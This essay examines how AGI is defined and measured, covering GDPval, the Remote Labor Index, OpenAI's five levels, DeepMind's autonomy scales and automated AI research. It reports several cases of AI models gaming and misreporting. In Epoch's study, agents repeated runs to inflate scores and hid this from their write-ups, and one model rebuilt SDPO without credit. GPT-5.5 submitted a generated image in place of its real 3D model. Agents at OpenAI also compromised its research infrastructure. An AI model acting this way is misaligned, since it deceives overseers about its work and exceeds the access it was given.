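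One of the scores reported at the launch came from ARC-AGI-3, an ARC Prize Foundation test that puts an AI system in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9 percent and quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt, who said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. An average human tester scores 48 percent, according to TechRepublic. The foundation called Astra's result meaningful progress but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

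That seems right, for two reasons. Learning an unfamiliar game quickly is part of general intelligence and would help in many jobs, but nobody has shown how well it predicts performance in them. The software around a model can also change its score. Nvidia had reached 100 percent on the public part of the same test by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model that scored only about 30 percent without them.

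Some of OpenAI's other evidence was closer to paid work. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. But OpenAI welcomed the AGI era without publishing Astra's result on GDPval, the benchmark it had built to measure economically valuable work and the test that most resembles its definition of AGI. Given that definition, TechRepublic found it odd that the launch materials left GDPval out. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, because OpenAI's models had already scored so highly on GDPval that it was becoming less useful for telling new ones apart.

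### How GDPval compares AI with professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure AI on a broad sample of the work people do at computers. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, then selected the mainly digital occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled every task listed for each occupation in a US government database as digital or not. An occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60 percent of it, weighted by factors such as each task's importance and frequency. The final list had 44 occupations, from film editors to compliance officers.

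The researchers then recruited people who had worked in these occupations for 14 years on average to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and the finished work that a professional produced in response. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client, using a price spreadsheet and standards that have to be looked up online. Other experts reviewed each task about five times on average and sent it back for changes where necessary. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, and the scores in the paper come from the 220 that OpenAI published.

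To grade a model, an expert in the same occupation reviews the request and files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour. The headline score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the model's work to the professional's or called it a tie. The grading can't always have been blind, since Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts grading the same comparison agreed 71 percent of the time.

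Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original tests, with 47.6 percent. OpenAI was grading its own products against its rivals', so the win by Anthropic's model is somewhat reassuring. By February 2026 the top score was 74 percent, and OpenAI reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 when it released the model.

These figures are the share of comparisons in which a model's work beat or tied a professional's, so the remaining 15 percent for GPT-5.5 are losses to a professional rather than wrong answers. A second, equally good professional would also lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review from the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the model with the 74 percent score won 60 percent of its comparisons outright and tied 14 percent. With the same share of ties, an equally good professional would have won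 43 percent, for a total score of 57 percent. On deliverables like these, the model was therefore already better than the professionals it was compared with.

Ties matter under the charter's definition, however, because it requires AGI to outperform people, not just match them. Another version of the same model scored 71 percent on GDPval with ties included, but only 50 percent on wins alone. Whether it outperformed the professionals on "most" tasks therefore depends on whether ties count.

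GDPval also covers only part of the economy. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, less than a third of total American pay, and it tests only their computer-based tasks. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work, unless one assumed similar results in the occupations it omits.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues against choosing occupations by their share of GDP. It predicts that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields, and its own benchmark focuses on those, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. That may well be the better way to track the most advanced models, but the charter says "most" work, so a test for that has to cover ordinary occupations, including ones where nobody would pay for the best model.

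### How the Remote Labor Index compares AI with freelancers

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) appeared a few weeks after GDPval. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, who worked mainly at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected projects that people had already been paid to do. They started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that involved physical labour, results that take time to appear, or output that a judge couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. They then advertised in each of the remaining 43 categories and hired 358 freelancers, who sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each.

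Checking and cleaning left 240 projects, some from sources other than Upwork. Each has a client's brief, the files needed to do the work and a professional's deliverable. In one project, the freelancer had to build a 3D model of earbuds from photographs and animate five of their features. The researchers keep 230 projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

Three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

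Manus, the best of the first six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2 percent, so they tended to be the lower-priced ones. Many of the failures were basic. Almost 18 percent of the deliverables had corrupted files, more than a third were incomplete, and one agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one.

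By July 2026 the top rate was several times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement since 2025 probably came from better working conditions. The first agents had an hour for each project and little suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it was satisfied. But all three of the newer models worked under broadly similar conditions, so these can't easily explain why Fable 5 did about twice as well as Opus 4.8. (It did have a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, mainly because it costs more to run.)

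| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Professionals write them, based on their own work | Mostly projects that freelancers had already sold |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | A client would accept it, and it is at least as good as the professional's |
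| First top score (2025) | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest top score found | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals 84.9 percent of the time on GDPval but 6.3 percent of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The model is the same, so the gap must come from differences in the tasks, the grading or the tools.

The kind of work is probably the main reason. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index requires output that judges can look at or listen to, and Brand and Burnham point out that this tilts it towards multimedia work, where models are generally weaker. The first-round results also fit this explanation, since agents did well at tasks such as writing reports, making logos and coding interactive charts, and badly at architecture and game development, where they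 had to inspect what they had made and fix it.

The projects take people four times as long, but the evidence is mixed on whether length matters as much. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that took a person less than two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the human time rose. Current models can't do some music transcription that a professional finishes quickly, yet they can finish in minutes coding that takes a person hours. Longer work seems to be harder for AI within some fields, but length doesn't explain much across fields as different as these.

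Tools account for part of the gap. The earlier agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or some other standard design programs, so they used weaker substitutes. A freelancer would have struggled with them too. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after researchers improved the software and extended the time limit.

The grading standards differ less than the scores do, since in both cases people judge the work by comparing it with a professional's. Using human judges affects the scores. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human verdicts on older AI models. It then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model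 of the room. The picture had come from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this, which takes some of the same skills that the AI workers lacked.

Someone could use GDPval to argue that AI already outperformed people at most of the work tested, or the Remote Labor Index to argue that it was far from doing so. Neither number gives the overall share of remote work that AI can do. The charter doesn't say which measure to use, and both sets of results predate GPT-6 Astra.

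### From a deliverable to a job

When AI beats a professional on a deliverable, it shows that the AI can do that work once somebody has decided that it needs doing, described it fully and gathered the files. Those steps are much of a job. Patwardhan and colleagues tested GPT-5 on GDPval requests cut to less than half their length, without details such as where to find data in the files and what format to use. It did worse, mostly because it had trouble working out the context. The ordinary version of GDPval also leaves out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on unwritten know-how.

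Epoch AI has tried to test AI under more realistic conditions, on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks the organisation does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Models have to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65 percent of the criteria on average. When one Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

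A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of general AI capability. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. The test covered only one research organisation, whose work may be harder to hand over than most office work. But it is the most direct evidence here about Brockman's claim, because it includes both Astra and its successor. It suggests that in November 2026 a model could lead the benchmarks and still not be employable. If "work" in the charter means tasks and not jobs, the result doesn't rule out that AI outperforms people at most of it.

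A model that falls short of an employee can still change how many employees a firm needs. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if an expert tries the model once, checks the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough:

*expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert spends checking, *H* is the time the expert would take to do the task alone, and *w* is how often the model's work beats the expert's. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a *w* of 0.39, which gives:

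*4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes*

GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, but using it this way saved only about a tenth of the expert's time. GPT-4o, with a *w* of 0.125, would have made the expert slower than working alone.

As models improve, checking their work becomes the bottleneck. Even if the model always won, the task would still take about 114 minutes, so the expert could do at most 3.6 times as much work. By the staffing formula in the first section, AI would have taken over about 72 percent of the time behind each deliverable, and demand would have to grow 3.6-fold to keep everyone employed. The estimate is rough because experts would probably get faster at checking, and because the researchers left out the time firms spend reviewing people's work. But it shows that AI could displace many workers even if a person still checked every piece of work.

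The saving would be far larger if a firm stopped checking the work, but the risk of doing so depends more on the worst mistakes than on the average. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but not as good as the professional's. About 3 percent of the losses would have been catastrophic in real life, for example because the model gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. GPT-5 lost roughly 60 percent of the time, so about one deliverable in 55 would have been catastrophic. At one deliverable per working day, an employer could expect a catastrophe about every 11 weeks. Newer models may do much better, and the researchers didn't measure how often professionals make equally bad mistakes. A win rate doesn't measure how often either makes catastrophic mistakes, because it counts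 every loss equally, however bad the work.

Producing a deliverable is closer to doing the whole job for freelancers than for employees. A client on Upwork usually wants a finished product and doesn't plan to employ anyone. If an AI agent can produce it to the same standard for less money, the client can use the agent instead, fully replacing the freelancer. The Remote Labor Index is therefore a better guide to replacement than GDPval, at least for this kind of work. However, it excludes projects that require the freelancer to interact with the client, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent scoring 100 percent might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

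Mazeika and colleagues nonetheless expect AI that can do all current remote work to differ from earlier machines. Calculators took over the work of people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people moved to next. An AI system that could do everything from architecture to audio editing, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general skills that carried over to new jobs. If so, a high enough score would be evidence about work that doesn't exist yet, which the charter definition leaves open. Fable 5's score of 15.8 percent is far too low to test this idea.

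## Ladders of progress that end in agents and organizations

OpenAI's charter describes only the end point, AGI, so AI developers have also divided the path to it into levels. Google DeepMind researchers published one set of levels in November 2023, and OpenAI showed its employees a different set in July 2024. AI moves up OpenAI's levels partly by working with less human involvement, whereas Google DeepMind grades autonomy on a separate scale. Since October 2025, OpenAI has also had target dates for building an AI research intern and then a full AI researcher.

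### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's leaders presented the levels at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024. The levels became public two days later in a Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress. They planned to show the levels to investors and might change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. The leaders told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 but close to level 2, and demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that they thought showed something like human reasoning.

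The descriptions below come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*. The last column gives rough human equivalents. Only the doctorate and the several days come from OpenAI, and the rest is interpretation.

| Level | OpenAI's description | Rough human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Someone to talk to |
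| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | A person with a doctorate but no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | An employee left alone for several days |
| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | An inventor |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | A whole firm |

At each higher level, AI matches a larger human unit and works longer before anyone has to step in. A chatbot's user reads each reply before asking for the next. An agent acts on a user's behalf for days, and an organization can last for decades as its members change.

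METR measures something close to this length by estimating how long tasks take a skilled person and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The length grew roughly 1,440-fold in about four years, which is between ten and eleven doublings. Twelve hours is a day and a half of office work, so another doubling or two would reach "several days".

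But these are the hours a person would need, not the hours a model can stay on task. A 50 percent success rate is also well below what employers expect. If nobody corrected its mistakes, the model would complete a project of five such tasks in a row only about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵).

Level 4 fits the pattern less well. OpenAI's document describes AI that can "aid in invention", which could mean helping a human inventor, while Bloomberg's report describes AI that comes up with innovations itself. Invention also may not come after agency. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps scientists make discoveries, but it can't hold a conversation or run errands. Plenty of people run shops and taxi firms without doctoral-level problem-solving skills. The five levels may be different abilities rather than steps that AI has to take in order.

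AGI isn't one of the levels on OpenAI's scale. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether OpenAI would claim AGI at level 5, level 4 or a level 6 it hadn't mentioned. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was still in force at the time, and Goldman suspected that the vagueness might be deliberate.

Level 5 isn't equivalent to the charter definition either. AI that could do all the work of a law firm might be useless at most other work, while AI that outperformed people at most individual tasks might be unable to coordinate a thousand such tasks.

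### What is left for people at level 5

Suppose an insurance firm employs 40 people. At level 3, AI agents might process claims for days at a time while a manager assigns the work and handles complaints. At level 5, AI can do the managing too. If the firm handed over everything AI could do, none of the 40 would still have a job. The firm would still have owners, customers and a regulator. It would probably also need a few directors to sign the accounts, since company law usually requires people in that role.

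But level 5 describes a capability, and someone could use it to expand a firm instead of replacing its staff. A furniture maker who works alone could have AI do the work of accounting, marketing and legal departments that they could never afford to staff. That would be augmentation, because the furniture maker would still do and direct the work and would earn more from it. Any accountant they used to pay would lose a customer, though, so some replacement might still happen outside the firm.

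The size of the organization also matters a lot, and OpenAI did not specify it. A two-person translation bureau and a national health service are both organizations, but AI that could run the bureau would be only a modest advance on AI that could translate.

If OpenAI had large organizations in mind, the top of its ladder seems to describe superintelligence rather than human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general areas. He describes three forms: one that thinks like a person but faster, one that combines many lesser minds, and one that is vastly smarter than any person. AI doing the work of an organization looks like the combined form. Level 4 AI might count as the vastly smarter form if it invented things that people couldn't. Even a level 2 reasoner might count as the faster form, since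 it would solve doctoral-level problems much faster than someone with a doctorate.

This argument is weak for levels 2 and 4. Solving basic problems quickly is only a small part of what a mind does, and people invent things all the time. The argument is stronger for level 5. An ordinary company isn't superintelligent by Bostrom's standard, so an AI that only matched one wouldn't be either. But a developer that had built one AI organization could run thousands of copies of it, which no company can do with its staff. AI probably wouldn't stay at the level of a human organization for long.

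### Google DeepMind's two scales

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI performance against adults who have the relevant skill. "Emerging" AI is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. "Competent" AI is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" AI is at or above the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" (originally "Virtuoso") AI is at or above the 99th, and "Superhuman" AI is better than everyone.

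Each rating applies to either narrow or general AI. General AI has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and its rating depends on the level it reaches at most of them. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at short essays and simple code, but it rated only as Emerging AGI because it was worse at most other tasks.

Morris and colleagues match the charter definition to Exceptional AGI and call it OpenAI's "threshold of labor replacement". The match is debatable, since AI at the 60th percentile would already outperform most people in an occupation. But the phrase shows that researchers at a rival company understood the charter to be about replacing labour.

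The autonomy scale describes how people and AI divide the work:

| Autonomy level | Who does what | AI that would probably make it workable |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A person does everything | None |
| 1. Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when a person calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
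| 3. Collaborator | A person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some subtasks | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI works fully autonomously | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

According to Morris and colleagues, greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. For example, the chess program Stockfish rates as Superhuman narrow AI because no person can beat it, but people can use it at different levels of autonomy without any change in its ability. A player who trains by exploring positions with it is using it as a collaborator, at autonomy level 3. If it were left to play strangers on a website all night, it would be an agent, at least within chess. At a tournament that bans computer help, the players are at level 0.

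The researchers give a similar example about driving. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, people may still want to drive for fun, and learners will have to drive to pass a driving test.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It names its five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer), which makes it easier to see what is left for people to do. When the user is a consultant, AI does the work and asks the person for advice, the reverse of Google DeepMind's level 2.

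OpenAI's agents act on a user's behalf, and Google DeepMind's paper puts fully autonomous AI at the top of its second scale, although Axios wrote that neither company's five levels mention AI acting on its own initiative. The companies differ more over what counts as progress. If a model solved problems better than 99 percent of specialists but always waited for someone to ask, OpenAI could hardly place it above level 2 unless it helped with an invention. Google DeepMind would call it Exceptional and note that people were using it as a consultant. OpenAI's ladder therefore better supports the premise that the target is AI that works in place of people.

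However, workers could still be displaced under Google DeepMind's scales. Morris and colleagues list mass labour displacement as a risk at autonomy level 4, where people still guide the AI. Ten people might be enough to guide AI doing the work of a hundred. Competition may also limit a firm's choice of autonomy level. The GDPval estimates suggested that checking the AI's work takes up most of the time once models are good enough, so a firm that keeps people in charge may have higher costs than a competitor that doesn't.

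Measuring these levels is also difficult. Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no benchmark and didn't set the share of tasks a general system must pass, although they expected it to be very high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* praises them for stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but says they need to specify more fully how human percentiles translate into levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that AI isn't simply either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered (*Defining AI Agents*, 2026). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the Google DeepMind levels with a list of the human mental abilities that AGI should match, partly because existing benchmarks lack good comparisons with people.

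### The automated AI researcher

Altman and Pachocki announced OpenAI's goals and target dates in an October 2025 livestream, and Altman restated them in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces. OpenAI wanted an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by September 2026, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal." Pachocki described a fully autonomous researcher that could run its own projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

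OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher partly took the place of a definition of AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman, when asked when AGI would happen, said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He said OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher and define that "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

AI research is a small occupation, so automating it would fall far short of automating "most economically valuable work". But it could speed up AI development, and with it the automation of everyone else's work. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its own more capable successor without human help.

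In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki changed the wording, but their plan kept the automated AI researcher as a goal. Their cautious forecast for March 2028 had AI doing part of the research "in tandem with our own researchers", whereas the 2025 goal was a complete researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interprets this as backing away from fully autonomous research, which is only partly right because the company hadn't dropped the target.

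By September the wording had changed again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision", and is making strong progress towards that goal by March 2028. On Google DeepMind's autonomy scale, the researcher that Pachocki described in 2025 would be an agent (level 5). Research done in tandem sounds like level 3, and supervised research probably belongs at level 4. OpenAI has revised the role of people more clearly than the skills it wants the AI to have, and a researcher that can work under supervision might also be able to work without it.

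### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the intern goal on time. By "research intern" it meant AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, which would come to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. Researchers in the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

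*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes the 3.1 figure as days of "research output", but OpenAI measured how long agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that spends all night on a buggy experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

OpenAI's data on success are more informative. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This is compatible with having built an intern, since interns need help too, but a researcher that ran its own projects would need far less.

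Agents also do little of the planning. OpenAI sorted their output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn reports that when OpenAI published its figures, Pachocki was also calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

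Anthropic described a smaller role for people in its own research in June 2026, when it said that humans were responsible for only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, The Decoder reports. That doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's account, because decisions vary in importance. Choosing an approach for the next year might matter more than a thousand choices about which experiment to run next.

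OpenAI gives one clear example of agents taking over work from people. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers asked coding agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions to free up time to improve its systems. In the first section's terms, AI replaced those people at a task, and they kept their jobs. The post gives no hiring figures, so it is unclear whether OpenAI now needs fewer researchers than it otherwise would.

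### Can AI do a whole research project?

Epoch AI tested something closer to the 2028 goal. In its evaluation, agents had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyse the results without human help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and had no internet access.

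The researchers compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either model to have seen it. The measure was how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method an agent could match:

*share of gain = (agent's score − existing method's score) ÷ (SDPO's score − existing method's score)*

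On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method had scored 50 and SDPO 60, for example, Sol would have scored 53.5. But Sol's method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeating runs. After Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded the illegitimate gains, the share fell to 15 percent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no real improvement.

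Both models' write-ups were misleading. When the models failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

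By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Neither model fully solved the task, even though both seemed to know the answer, which suggests that AI still has trouble implementing ideas as well as coming up with them.

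The test was harsh in that it compared agents with SDPO, a published success, when most human researchers' ideas fail. An agent could do worse than SDPO and still do as well as a typical researcher does in a typical month. The results are also preliminary because they are based on a single innovation, as Owen and Bye acknowledge.

But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result. It describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

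These findings are consistent with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks, described them and stepped in when agents went wrong. The month it released Sol, OpenAI said that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety framework. By autumn 2026, AI could do much of the work of a research project, but people still had to decide what to investigate and check whether the answer was true.

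It is hard to predict whether this will still be true in March 2028. Owen and Bye call progress "exceptionally fast" and expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If that continues, OpenAI may find it harder to show that it has built an automated researcher than to build one.

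## AI described as an employee and as a country of geniuses

OpenAI's target of an automated researcher is fairly narrow compared with other descriptions of what AI developers are building, which cover nearly everything people do at a computer. Some compare AI to a new remote employee, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares it to a country of geniuses.

### The drop-in remote worker

The best-known description of AI as an employee is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published after leaving OpenAI. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's work by 2027. He expected faster chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms to produce a leap in ability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but that alone might yield only a much cleverer chatbot. Turning the chatbot into a worker would also take "unhobbling",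 his term for removing the obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has.

Even someone very good at maths would do badly on a hard problem if they had to answer with the first thing that came to mind. Early language models worked under roughly that handicap until researchers got them to reason step by step. Removing such handicaps, or "unhobbling", can make a big difference. On a set of METR's tasks for agents, the basic version of GPT-4 scored 5 percent, and the version OpenAI released, which had more training, scored 20 percent. Further training, tools and supporting software brought the score to nearly 40 percent.

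Aschenbrenner thought three obstacles still kept the chatbots of 2024 from being useful colleagues. The simplest was that they could barely use a computer. He compared ChatGPT to a person in an isolated box whom you could only text, whereas an employee joins video calls, emails people, reads shared documents and uses the firm's software.

Chatbots also couldn't work on anything for long. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Aschenbrenner treated each token as a word of a person's inner monologue. At 100 tokens a minute, a working week of thought comes to:

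*100 × 60 minutes × 40 hours = 240,000 tokens*

Models in 2024 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which is like a person thinking about a problem for a few minutes. A project that takes a person months would need millions of tokens. Aschenbrenner guessed that models mainly had to learn to plan and to notice their own mistakes, and that a little extra training might be enough.

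The third obstacle was that a chatbot knew nothing about the company using it. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a smart recruit who had started five minutes earlier and hadn't read the company's documents or met the team. The same recruit would be useful a month later. Aschenbrenner suggested that a model could learn about the company in a similar way if it could take in a very large amount of text at once.

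An agent without these handicaps would be a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, message colleagues, use their software and work by itself for weeks to finish a large project.

AI has come a long way on two of the three since 2024. GPT-6 Astra can operate ordinary office software, and METR's estimates put the best models of 2026 at tasks that take a person many hours, although they succeed only half the time. Learning a firm's ways seems to have improved less, judging by how far models fell short of employees in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work. (They may have failed for other reasons too, since the test doesn't isolate memory.)

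### Why it might spread quickly

Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to spread much faster than earlier AI products. A firm that buys an AI tool usually has to change its procedures and connect the tool to its systems before it gains much. A firm that takes on a drop-in worker would already have what the worker needed, because it has been hiring people for years. He thought AI might reach this point before firms had finished integrating the earlier tools, in which case AI's economic value would jump suddenly, in what he called a "sonic boom".

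Suppose an insurance broker can buy a tool that would save $200,000 a year, but integrating it would take 18 months and cost $300,000. If the broker expects a drop-in AI worker to be available in two years, the tool would run for only six months before becoming obsolete. It would save $100,000, less than it cost to integrate, so the broker does better by waiting. If most firms reason like this, they will use little AI while it gets steadily more capable, then adopt a great deal at once. Slow adoption today would therefore be weak evidence that people's jobs are safe. Imas similarly argues that firms are more willing to pay for AI that can do a whole job.

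But a firm also gives recruits passwords, a spending limit and a manager, and holds them responsible if they approve a fraudulent invoice. It would have to make the same decisions for an AI agent, and the hospitals and insurers in the first section show how long such decisions can take. Aschenbrenner accepted that regulation and other social choices could easily slow things down in medicine and law.

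The easiest way to adopt AI, putting an agent into an existing job, may not be the most productive. An agent that can do a week's work overnight gains a firm little if it then has to wait days for a team meeting. A competitor that designed its whole operation around agents might overtake that firm.

Of the targets so far, the drop-in remote worker sounds most like replacement, because it would fill a job that a person has or could have had. Aschenbrenner wrote of "drop-in remote worker replacements" and defined AGI as AI that could fully automate "my or my friends' job". Yet he also described models that would "work beside us as coworkers". The description is clear that AI would do a whole job, but it leaves open whether anyone would lose one, since a firm can give an agent the job of someone it has just laid off or use it for work it never had the money to pay anyone to do.

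### Companies that adopted the idea

AI companies soon used similar language about their own plans, though none of them credited Aschenbrenner. In *Reflections*, a blog post from January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it called them a large step towards a "virtual collaborator", because they could keep track of context and stay focused on longer projects. These skills are much the same as the ones Aschenbrenner wanted, although a collaborator sounds more like someone who works with you than someone who takes your place.

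Elon Musk's xAI aimed to emulate a whole company rather than an employee. In August 2025 it applied to trademark the name Macrohard, a play on Microsoft. Particle.news' *Musk Unveils TeslaxAI ‘Macrohard’ Project Pairing Grok With Real‑Time Digital Agent* cites a Business Insider report that the project then stalled as its leaders left. Musk later presented it as a joint project with his car company, Tesla. A news report on the announcement in LexisNexis' *Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that could emulate the functions of software companies. In Musk's design, xAI's Grok model decides what to do, and a Tesla-built agent carries it out by processing the last five seconds of a computer's screen and controlling the keyboard and mouse.

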